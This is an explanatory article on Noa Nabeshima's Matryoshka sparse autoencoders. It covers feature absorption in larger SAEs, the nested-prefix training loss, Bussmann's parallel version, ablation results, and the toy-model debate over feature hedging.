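# Noa Nabeshima's 2024 proposal of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

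## Why larger sparse autoencoders lose general concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima published *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The post reports that a larger SAE captures more detail than a smaller one, but general concepts that the smaller one represented cleanly develop gaps or disappear. Nabeshima proposes training a large SAE whose first units must also work on their own as a smaller SAE, a design named after Russian nesting dolls.

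SAEs exist because neurons are hard to interpret. Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Most of these numbers don't stand for a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The explanation they favour is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, spread across many neurons. A concept represented this way is called a feature, and an SAE is a tool for recovering features from the activations.

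### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes in an activation vector $a$ and produces an approximate copy, $\hat a$, by way of a much longer list $f$ that consists mostly of zeros. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, the SAE's basic unit, and measures how strongly that latent fires. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, and the reconstruction is the sum of the decoder vectors of the latents that fired, each scaled by its latent's activation.

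Training minimises a sum of two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The SAE's training loss adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, which discourages many latents from firing at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Nabeshima uses a logarithmic penalty instead of a plain sum of latent activations, and calls these otherwise ordinary SAEs "vanilla".

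Two numbers describe how well an SAE balances sparsity and reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.3 accounts for 70 percent of the variation. Letting more latents fire lowers the FVU, so researchers usually compare SAEs at the same L0. Neither number measures whether a latent means what it appears to mean.

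Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that because language models learn many concepts, an autoencoder has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones. Bricken and colleagues had already scaled from 512 latents to 131,072 on a one-layer model. A larger SAE also reconstructs better because it has more directions available.

### Splitting and absorption

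Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that a feature in a small SAE often splits into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. With 512 latents, one latent fired on text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third, which they couldn't explain at first, fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more base64 latents. They called this feature splitting and were not very worried about it, because they saw a small SAE as a summary of the model's features and a large one as adding distinctions that nobody had thought to look for.

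Patrick Leask and co-workers found that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The others represent old concepts more sparsely. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite this finding in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the paper that grew out of the post.

Chanin and colleagues found a worse form of feature splitting. They studied first letters because the correct answer is always clear and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can identify the letter. In one SAE from a public collection for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

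The decoder vector of latent 1085, the "short" latent, points only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as that of the main latent. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues then switched latents off one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after removing the "starts with S" component from it, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge of the first letter was passing through the "short" latent.

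Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for when a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. Absorption makes latents harder to interpret than harmless splitting does. If "starts with L" splits into a latent for capital L and a latent for lowercase l, both are easy to find and describe. An absorbed latent appears to represent the whole concept but has exceptions that no one would guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also found it in SAEs trained on visual data.

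### Why a hole lowers the loss

A small calculation shows that absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a parent feature $p$ and a child feature $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the child appears only when the parent does, as "short" appears only when "starts with S" does. The input is then $p + c$ whenever the child is present.

An SAE with one latent for the parent feature $p$ and one for the child feature $c$ reconstructs the input $p + c$ perfectly with an L0 of 2. If the child latent's decoder vector instead points along $p + c$, and the parent latent stays off whenever the child is present, the reconstruction is still perfect but the L0 falls to 1. Inputs that contain only the parent use one latent in both arrangements. Since both have zero reconstruction error, they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower when the parent latent stays off for inputs that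 contain the child.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls all the way from one arrangement to the other. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent latent has encoder vector $p - \delta c$ and decoder vector $p$, while the child latent has encoder vector $c$ and decoder vector $c + \delta p$. On the input $p + c$ the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, which gives

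$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

for every value of $\delta$. If $P_{both}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together and $P_{parent}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the expected sparsity penalty is proportional to

$$P_{both}\,(2 - \delta) + P_{parent}$$

This shrinks steadily as $\delta$ rises, so ordinary gradient descent can move from no absorption to full absorption in small steps.

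Holding every decoder vector at length 1, as Bricken and colleagues do, doesn't remove the incentive for the child latent to absorb the parent. Without that constraint, the child's decoder vector grows longer as it absorbs the parent, so it adds more to the reconstruction per unit of activation. With the constraint, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, at full absorption, which is still less than the total activation of 2 from two latents firing at 1 each.

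The proof compares solutions within one family, so it shows which of them the loss favours but not what training will find. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, its parent, but kept the same overall frequency, the parent's latent developed this hole.

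Larger SAEs are more prone to absorption because it requires a separate latent for the child. When an SAE has few latents, using one for a single word is less effective than using it for something else. Among the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the wider and sparser ones showed more absorption, though no choice of width or sparsity eliminated it.

### Lily and Sue

Nabeshima's own example comes from a much smaller language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model has four layers and, according to the package page for *TinyModel*, 44 million parameters. To see how latents change with scale, Nabeshima trained vanilla "reference" SAEs on it with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents. These are labelled S/0 (the smallest) to S/5 (the largest), and a second number identifies the latent, so S/2/65 is latent 65 of the 300-latent SAE. The SAEs in the example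 take as input the model's activations just before the attention step of its final layer.

| Latent | Size of SAE | Fires on |
|---|---|---|
| S/2/65 | 300 | female names, "she", "her", "girl"; among rarer tokens "aunt", "queen" and "doll" |
| S/3/66 | 1,000 | nearly the same tokens, but often not "Lily" or "Sue" |
| S/3/359 | 1,000 | "Lily", "Lilly", "Lila", "Luna" |
| S/3/861 | 1,000 | "Sue" |

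S/2/65 and S/3/66 look like the same latent until one checks the two names. (Nabeshima at one point gives the parent as S/2/101, apparently a slip, since the figure of these latents in Bussmann and colleagues has S/2/65.)

In Nabeshima's account, one latent begins to pick up female words during training and another begins to pick up "Lily". Every "Lily" is also a female word, so the penalty pushes the "female" direction into the Lily latent's decoder vector, and the general latent stops firing on "Lily". The larger SAE can now distinguish Lily from Sue. Its decoder vectors probably still contain the information that both are female, but a researcher who looks only at which latents fire can no longer see it.

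A small SAE has a clean latent for "female names" or "words in quotes". In a larger SAE, that latent has holes, or exceptions. In a still larger one, the general latent is gone and only specific latents remain. Nabeshima calls this end state fragmentation. If every name had its own latent, the activations would not show that the model groups some names as female.

This fragmentation makes it harder to trace circuits, the sets of internal parts that together carry out a task. Samuel Marks and co-workers had developed a method for finding circuits made of SAE latents. Suppose one step in a circuit depends on whether a token is a name. With a "name" latent, that step is a single node in the diagram. After fragmentation, it might be a hundred nodes, one for each name, and the reader has to notice what they have in common. Going back to a small SAE only helps if no other step depends on a particular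 name. A circuit can use a general and a specific feature at the same place in the model, in which case no single size of vanilla SAE provides both. Nabeshima considers using several sizes at once but sees no clear way to combine them, and would much rather have one SAE per location with both kinds of latent.

Chanin and colleagues worry more about detection. If someone uses a latent to watch for bias or deceptive behaviour, it will miss every absorbed case, and nothing in its usual behaviour shows this.

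Losing a general latent matters more if the model itself uses the general concept, which Nabeshima thinks is likely. The switching-off experiments support that view fairly directly for first letters, but for the female-words latents the evidence is the list of tokens on which they fire.

Nabeshima also picked these latents by hand, using an online tree viewer built to find such cases. The viewer starts from a latent in one reference SAE and searches the next larger SAE for related latents. For each candidate child, it computes how similar the two latents' activations are on only the tokens where the child fires. It then scales the result by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's, which is meant to give less weight to latents that barely fire. Candidates that score above 0.6 become children, and the search repeats from each of them. A latent with several possible parents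 appears only under the best match, so the trees make the relationships look simpler than they are. Bussmann and colleagues describe the trees as targeted explorations of latents that may show absorption, and caution against reading them as a map of the model. The Lily and Sue latents therefore show that absorption happens in this model, but not how often.

### Scores for absorption and concept removal

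Estimating how often absorption occurs requires a score computed over many unselected cases. Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate is the share of tokens whose first letter a probe identifies correctly but for which none of the SAE's first-letter latents activate and a more specific latent supplies the letter information instead. They think it probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where general latents fire weakly or several specific latents together supply the information. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a public suite of tests for SAEs, uses a variant that checks whether the specific latent accounts for at least 40 percent of the activation's component along the probe's direction, instead of switching latents off. This change makes the score usable at every layer of a model.

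SAEBench also has two tests of how cleanly switching off a few latents removes a concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, such as biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It then switches off the latents most tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier distinguishes the professions on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class makes the classifier for that class less accurate without affecting the classifiers for other classes.

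In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin recommended that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. He checked the SAEBench scores for random noise, for agreement with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and for the ability to distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. SCR and TPP each failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings.

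## How the method trains nested prefixes

Nabeshima's remedy in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024) is to sometimes train the general latents without the specific ones. When the "Lily" latent is absent, a "female words" latent has to fire on "Lily" itself. To do this, Nabeshima puts the latents in order and trains several prefixes of the SAE at once. A prefix is the first $m$ latents, which have to reconstruct the model's activations without the later ones. Nabeshima cites two older methods, nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning, as inspiration.

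### The two precursors

The units of an ordinary autoencoder have no meaningful order, since shuffling them gives an equally good solution. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, imposed an order by random truncation. For each training example, they drew a cut-off $b$, deleted every unit after it, and trained the rest to reconstruct the example. Because the early units often have to reconstruct examples without the later ones, they learn the most useful information. For a simple autoencoder with a linear decoder and orthonormal decoder vectors, they proved that the single best solution is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary and orders them from most variation to least.

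Late units train very slowly under this scheme because the cut-off rarely includes them. In one run with 100 units, the chance of drawing a cut-off above 50 was about 0.005, and the chance of reaching unit 100 was about 0.00003. To address this, Rippel and colleagues froze each unit once it had converged and moved on to the next.

In *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues instead used a few fixed sizes and computed a loss at each one in every training step. One of their image classifiers represents a picture as 2,048 numbers. They trained it to classify from the first 8 numbers, the first 16, and so on, doubling until it used all 2,048, and added the nine losses with equal weight. At each size, it was at least as accurate as a classifier trained separately for that size. Nabeshima's method combines the random lengths of nested dropout with the summed losses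 of Kusupati and colleagues.

### One training step

For each batch of tokens, the encoder runs once and gives the activation $f_i$ of every latent. The algorithm then picks a set $M$ of ten prefix lengths. One of them is always the full SAE, and the other nine are random draws from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short lengths but has a long tail. If $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents is

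$$\hat a_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

and the loss adds up an ordinary SAE loss for each prefix:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \left( \|a - \hat a_m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} s(f_i) \right)$$

A vanilla SAE is the special case in which $M$ contains only the full length.

The function $s$ is the logarithmic sparsity penalty, which Nabeshima likens to the square-root and tanh penalties that other researchers use. All three flatten out as an activation grows, so the penalty depends more on whether a latent fires than on how strongly it fires.

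Nabeshima uses a controller, shared by Glen Taggart, that adjusts the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ during training to hit a target L0. Matryoshka and vanilla SAEs can therefore be compared at nearly the same L0. *how matryoshka sparse autoencoders recover feature*, a replication built on Nabeshima's code, set a target of 30, and the two SAEs reached 29.9 and 30.1.

Bussmann and colleagues give the Pareto distribution's shape parameter as 0.5 for their toy-model runs. With that value and a shortest length of 1, the chance that a random prefix reaches latent $m$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. In an SAE with 25,000 latents, this chance is about 9 percent for latent 100 and 0.4 percent for latent 10,000. Without the full-length prefix, latent 20,000 would take part in fewer than one batch in a hundred. Rippel and colleagues had the same problem with their late units.

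Because the prefixes overlap, the algorithm adds each latent's contribution to a running sum once instead of doing ten separate forward passes, which would be slow. It starts from the decoder bias, adds the contributions of the latents up to the shortest length in $M$, and computes the first loss. It then adds only the latents between that length and the next one, computes another loss, and repeats this for the remaining lengths. Nabeshima reports that training takes 1.5 times as long as it does for a standard SAE.

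### Why the hole stops paying

In this example, the parent $p$ and child $c$ from the earlier calculation are "female" and "Lily". The "female" latent comes early in the order and the "Lily" latent comes late. On a "Lily" token, either both latents fire, or the "female" latent fails to fire and the "Lily" latent represents both features.

| On a "Lily" token | Full SAE: squared error | Full SAE: active latents | Prefix with "female" only: squared error | Prefix with "female" only: active latents |
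|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hole | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hole | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the full SAE, the hole still lowers the loss. In the prefix that contains only the "female" latent, no other latent can supply $p$, so the hole raises the squared error from 1 to 2.

The hole still saves one active latent in every loss that includes the "female" latent, so the outcome depends on how many of those losses leave out "Lily". Suppose $n$ prefixes contain "female" but not "Lily", $N$ prefixes contain both, and each active latent costs a flat $\lambda$. The hole then adds $n$ to the total error and saves $\lambda(n + N)$ in penalties. It pays only if

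$$\lambda > \frac{n}{n + N}$$

For a vanilla SAE, $n$ is zero, so with any penalty the hole lowers the loss. With one prefix of each kind, as in the table, the hole lowers the loss only if the penalty for one active latent exceeds half the squared error that the latent removes.

*HiPACE* (2026) makes a more formal argument for a parent with many children. It assumes that the smallest prefix is a single latent pointing along the parent. Firing a child's latent as well then adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes $\alpha^2$ of squared error, where $\alpha$ is the length of the child's own component, so the child latent fires when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. But the average input contains a little of every child as well as the parent, and the loss alone doesn't guarantee that the first latent points along the parent. Guaranteeing this requires a further assumption about centring, symmetry or the course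 of training.

### The order, number and length of prefixes

Nabeshima's code also re-sorts the latents at every batch. Latents with larger squared activations, weighted by the length of their decoder vectors, move toward the front. The post originally said that this kept important features in the short prefixes, but Nabeshima later rechecked the informal evidence, lost confidence in it, and edited the post. According to a comment on the post, training without re-sorting seems to give a slightly better FVU at a given L0, solves the toy model about as often, and is simpler to code. In another comment, Nabeshima reports weakly preferring the re-sorted latents after a quick look.

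Nabeshima also did little testing of the choice of the Pareto distribution, and asks whether another would work better. A long-tailed distribution does at least suit what SAEs learn. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that the importance of latents in vanilla SAEs follows a power law, so a few latents account for much of the total importance. They also compare Matryoshka training with training one vanilla SAE and pruning it to nested subsets of its latents, which takes less compute. But pruning alone can't repair absorption, because a general latent that already fails to fire on some inputs it should cover will still fail on them after pruning.

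The method does not seem sensitive to the choice of ten prefixes per batch. When a commenter suggested efficient code for computing a loss for every possible prefix, Nabeshima replied that the latents from a run with 100 prefixes had looked similar at a quick glance. Computing every prefix also takes less work than it sounds, because the running sum changes only when a latent fires. If 30 latents fire on a token, even 25,000 prefixes produce at most 31 different reconstructions of that token.

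Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, did something close to this for a related loss, which rewards good reconstruction at each number of active latents. They compute all the terms in one pass with a cumulative sum and specialised GPU code, and in their implementation this runs faster than the ordinary loss for a TopK SAE (one that keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token). However, losses over the active latents don't give the same protection against absorption. Bart Bussmann, who had also developed a Matryoshka SAE, explained why when a reader proposed a version that adds up the active latents one by one in index order. Once an "elephant" latent has absorbed "starts with E", the "starts with E" latent no longer fires on "elephant", so it isn't among the active latents and no term in the loss penalises its absence.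 The prefixes therefore have to run over positions in the whole dictionary, including latents that stayed off.

### Bussmann's version

Bussmann had worked on the idea independently and chosen the same name. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024), a week after Nabeshima's post. Both designs use the summed loss but differ in most other choices.

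| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes per batch | 10 | 5 |
| Prefix lengths | random, plus the full SAE | fixed at 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 |
| Sparsity | log penalty with a target L0 | BatchTopK with an average of 32 active latents |
| Order of latents | re-sorted at every batch | left to gradient descent |
| Language model | four-layer TinyStories model | Gemma-2-2B |

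Nabeshima asked in the post whether the method extends to SAEs that fix the number of active latents directly. It does extend to BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the $B \times K$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens and set the rest to zero, so the average L0 is $K$ but individual tokens can use more or fewer latents. BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but each latent that fires takes another latent's place in the budget, so there is still an incentive to economize on active latents, and the prefixes still have to counteract it.

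During training, all the latents share one budget, so a late latent can displace an early one. After training, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda replace the budget with a fixed threshold, so each latent's activation no longer depends on the others. A user can then run only the first 2,304 latents as a small SAE. Those latents make up a sixteenth of the dictionary but account for about two-thirds of the active latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda find this unsurprising because the first group contributes to all five losses and the last group to only one.

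They left open whether each prefix should have its own budget. Nabeshima similarly asks how strongly the penalty should apply to different latents, and whether a method from Rippel and colleagues would help. That method sets a separate coefficient for each unit so that the penalty's gradient keeps a fixed ratio to the reconstruction gradient. Nabeshima's loss already avoids the most basic imbalance because the penalty is inside each prefix loss, so a late latent that is seldom included in a prefix is seldom penalized. BatchTopK removes the coefficient, but it doesn't settle how active latents should be divided between general and specific concepts.

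SAEs often contain dead latents, which never fire. A standard extra loss revives them by training them to reconstruct whatever the full SAE misses, but this loss needed changing in the BatchTopK version. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) points out that the full SAE's error is a poor training signal for a dead latent near the front, because a short prefix misses far more than the full SAE does. Computing the extra loss separately for each prefix worked better, especially at low L0.

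Fixed lengths have since become common. *SynthSAEBench* uses four prefix lengths, from 128 to 4,096 latents. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses ten prefixes for SAEs trained on an image model, and applies the summed loss whether they use a plain sparsity penalty, TopK or BatchTopK.

### What the ablations found

Nabeshima and Bussmann then co-wrote a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. In its appendix, Bussmann and colleagues varied one design choice at a time in SAEs trained on 200 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. They judged the variants by absorption rate, spurious correlation removal (SCR), and how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The SCR results deserve less weight because Chanin later criticized that score.

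The post had asked whether to weight the prefix losses before adding them. Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds. For prefixes of 25, 50 and 100 percent of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. The language model's predictions improved to about the level of a plain BatchTopK SAE, but absorption and SCR got worse. They kept equal weights, since the gap in prediction closes anyway with longer training and larger SAEs. (Other weights may still be worth having for a different purpose, to offset feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features.)

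Changing the number of groups had a similar effect. With three nested sizes instead of five, predictions were better but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but predictions and automated interpretability scores fell significantly. Both experiments suggest that the method can be adjusted along a range from an ordinary SAE to a strongly nested one, with five equally weighted prefixes somewhere in the middle.

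They also tried stopping the gradients between groups. In the normal loss, the error of a long prefix can change the early latents as well as the late ones. If training treats the partial sum from the early latents as a constant, each group learns to add to what came before without altering it, which might protect general latents better. Absorption improved at low L0, but predictions, SCR and sparse probing (a test of how well a few latents can classify a concept) all got worse. Nabeshima had already tried this and found the later latents much less interpretable. Reducing the gradient instead of stopping it seemed to have the same effect, and Nabeshima had no explanation. Early latents apparently need some influence from the larger SAE.

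Random and fixed prefix lengths performed about equally in SAEs with 16,000 latents, though random lengths did slightly worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and sparse probing. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed lengths for their main experiment, partly because random lengths may complicate training across several GPUs.

### Latents that sit next to each other

Neither choice of lengths addresses a weakness that Nabeshima lists in the post. A prefix protects a general latent from a specific one only if it ends between them, and a random prefix almost never ends between two adjacent latents.

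In the condition $\lambda > n/(n + N)$, the threshold depends heavily on the positions of the parent and child. With the Pareto distribution described above, an SAE with 25,000 latents, and ten prefixes per batch, some prefix separates latent 100 (the parent) from latent 10,000 (the child) in more than half of all batches, and the hole lowers the loss on average only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.44. If the child is latent 101 instead, a prefix separates the two about once in 220 batches, and the threshold falls to about 0.0024. Using 100 prefixes per batch only raises this lower threshold to about 0.005, because most of the extra prefixes that include the parent also include the child. Nabeshima's suspicion that more prefixes wouldn't solve the problem looks right.

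Neighbours of this kind should be fairly common. Nabeshima expects absorption where the parent feature occurs alone about as often as it occurs with the child. Once the parent latent has a hole, it fires on the tokens where the parent feature is alone, and the child latent fires where the two features occur together. The two latents therefore contribute similar amounts to the reconstruction and tend to end up close together in the order.

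Fixed prefix lengths discourage absorption only between latents in different groups, which some cut always separates. No cut falls inside a group, so the incentive for absorption there is the same as in a vanilla SAE. Rippel and colleagues had noted that in nested dropout, similarly, the order of two neighbouring units stops mattering if no truncation can separate them. In the main Gemma SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, the last group runs from latent 30,721 to 65,536, more than half of the dictionary. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thought random lengths might prevent absorption within groups, but the ablation found no such advantage. However, the absorption rate covers only first letters, which are general enough that their latents probably land in an early group, away from the latents for particular words. Absorption between two narrower concepts in the last group could occur without affecting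 the score.

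## The toy model and the objection it drew

A language model's true features are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Nabeshima therefore tested the method first on artificial data with known features. These features form a tree, in which a child can appear only when its parent does, just as "Lily" implies "female". Each child has its own probability of appearing when its parent is present. Every feature has a random direction in a 30-dimensional space, orthogonal to all the others. When a feature is present, its length is about 1, and the input is the sum of the features present.

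Nabeshima gave each SAE as many latents as there were features and trained it for 20,000 steps. *Feature Hedging* (2025), a later forum post that reuses the toy model, describes its 20 features as three parents with three children each and eight features that occur independently. No two children occur together. The ICML paper by Bussmann and colleagues has its own version, with 20 dimensions, 20 latents and 40,000 training steps.

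The vanilla SAE develops the expected holes because its parent latents don't fire when one of their children does. In the Matryoshka SAE, every latent, including the parents, fires whenever its feature is present. Nabeshima writes in the abstract that Matryoshka SAEs "completely avoid" the problem in this toy model, but says in a later comment that this is true only of most runs. In the others, a few latents, usually just one, get stuck in a bad state.

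Even in the good runs, parent latents tend to fire more strongly when a child is present, although the parent feature itself is no stronger. The post lists this as an open question. The decoder vectors also mix features slightly. A parent latent's vector has a small positive cosine similarity with the child features (0 means no overlap, and 1 means the same direction). A child latent's vector has a small negative similarity with its siblings and a very small negative one with the parent.

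The toy model is also an easy test, because its features fit into the space without superposition and each can have its own latent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a 2024 post whose design Nabeshima's resembles, had already shown that a tied SAE also prevents absorption under such conditions. In a tied SAE, the encoder and decoder share the same vectors, so a latent can't detect one thing and write another. But in *Broken Latents* (2024), David Chanin (username chanind) and Till still found absorption or something like it in tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They attributed this to a real model almost certainly having more features than the SAE has latents. When they trained a tied SAE with only five latents on a toy model with 20 features, it mixed features too. Success on a toy model with one latent per feature is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on language models.

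### Why some mixing remains

A commenter on Nabeshima's post asked why the Matryoshka SAE didn't recover orthogonal features exactly. One possible cause was the random choice of prefixes, which sometimes leaves a parent and child unseparated. Nabeshima tested this by including every possible prefix in every batch. The better of two runs still showed the same small mixing of features, and in the other run the SAE missed one feature altogether.

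Nabeshima then proposed a different cause. Some prefixes contain the parent latent but not the child latent. These prefixes have a large error when the child feature is present, and the error shrinks if the parent latent represents a little of each child. In longer prefixes, the child latent has to cancel the parts of its siblings that the parent latent adds. This accounts for the positive and negative similarities between parents, children and siblings. Nabeshima couldn't explain the very small negative similarity between child latents and the parent feature.

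The commenter reduced the problem to a parent feature that occurs with probability 0.3 and two mutually exclusive child features that each occur with probability 0.4 when the parent is present. A Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes of one and three latents showed the same mixing. So did an ordinary SAE with a single latent, which blended both children into the parent. This contradicts the assumption behind the Matryoshka method that a sufficiently small SAE will learn the general feature cleanly.

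The comment reports trained SAEs without a formula, but a short calculation from its setup gives the size of the effect. Suppose the latent has a decoder vector $d$ of length 1 and fires at $d \cdot x$ on an input $x$, with no biases. Its average squared error is

$$E\|x\|^2 - E(d \cdot x)^2$$

Among inputs that contain the parent, 20 percent are the parent alone, with squared length 1, and 80 percent are the parent with one child, with squared length 2. The first term is therefore 1.8. The best $d$ makes the second term as large as possible, so it is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the three features:

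$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is about 1.34. Its eigenvector has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child, and it cuts the average error from 0.80 to 0.46.

| Input | Share of inputs with the parent | Error of pure parent direction | Error of best direction | Activation with best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
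| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Parent and one child | 80% | 1 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.46 | |

The pure parent direction perfectly reconstructs inputs where only the parent is active, but it misses the child on the other 80 percent of inputs. Blending in the child direction reduces accuracy on the first group but improves it more on the second. A stronger sparsity penalty wouldn't restore the pure direction, since the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

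The last column also suggests an answer to the post's question about activations. A parent latent that contains some of each child fires more strongly when a child is present. In this example, it then adds 1.05 times the parent feature, which is slightly too much, and 0.45 of each child. To correct the sum, the child latent has to add the remaining 0.55 of its own child and subtract 0.45 of the sibling and 0.05 of the parent. The parent term has the sign that Nabeshima couldn't explain. The actual mixing should be milder, because the loss on the full SAE pulls the parent latent back toward the pure parent direction.

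The commenter also worried about the order in which the SAE learns features. Suppose a parent occurs with probability 0.3 and length 2, and its child with probability 0.15 and length 10. Leaving out the parent adds an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$, while leaving out the child adds $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. The prefix losses can't fix this, because every prefix that includes the parent latent would also include the child latent. The commenter acknowledged that pairs this lopsided may never occur in language models.

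### What the SAE should learn

Nabeshima replied that the blend may not be a mistake. In the three-feature example, the inputs form three clusters that point in fairly similar directions: the parent alone, the parent with the first child, and the parent with the second. A reasonable SAE could have one latent for "one of these three clusters is active" and another latent for each cluster, and the general latent would naturally include some of the children's directions. Nabeshima called this reasoning sketchy and said that nobody had a good answer to how SAEs should behave in such cases. In the post, Nabeshima had already asked whether recovering the toy model's features is a reasonable goal.

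The commenter thought that if an SAE can't recover the true features in a simple example where they are known and there is no superposition, there is little reason to trust what it finds in a language model.

The commenter has the better case for the toy model, where the experimenter put in the parent as a separate direction that sometimes occurs alone. For a real model, the answer depends on the purpose and on whether later layers use the general concept separately from its instances, which clusters of activations can't show. The blended latent would still work as a detector in this example, since it fires both on the parent alone (0.86) and with a child (1.22). It would work less well for steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, because that would add some of both children along with the parent.

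*Broken Latents* repeated the one-latent experiment with an extra independent feature. The latent correctly left out that feature but still mixed in the children. The post concluded that Matryoshka SAEs were promising but imperfect, and that the problem should be milder if a parent occurs alone much more often than with any particular child.

Having many rare children also keeps the best direction close to the parent, even if the parent never occurs alone. When the calculation is extended to 100 equally common, mutually exclusive children, the best direction has a cosine of 0.995 with the parent. A "female names" latent would therefore stay close to the parent direction if many names were similarly common, but not if two names accounted for most of the cases.

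### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, developed the objection into a general account of what happens when an SAE has too few latents. They use the term feature hedging for the mixing of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a correlated feature. They contrast it with absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | squared reconstruction error |
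| Which features have latents | both | only one of the two |
| Effect of adding latents | worse | milder |
| Relation between features | parent and child | any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder | different distortions | roughly the same mixing |

The earlier forum post gives an exact formula for one parent and one child. If $\alpha$ is the parent's share of the latent and $1 - \alpha$ the child's, the best latent satisfies

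$$P_{parent}\,\alpha^2 + (2P_{both} - P_{parent})\,\alpha - P_{both} = 0$$

where $P_{parent}$ is the probability that the parent occurs alone and $P_{both}$ the probability that the two occur together. The solution is $\alpha = 1$, the pure parent, only if the child never occurs. For a parent that occurs alone 20 percent of the time and with its child 5 percent of the time, the formula puts the child's weight at 0.24 times the parent's. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on exactly this case and found about a quarter.

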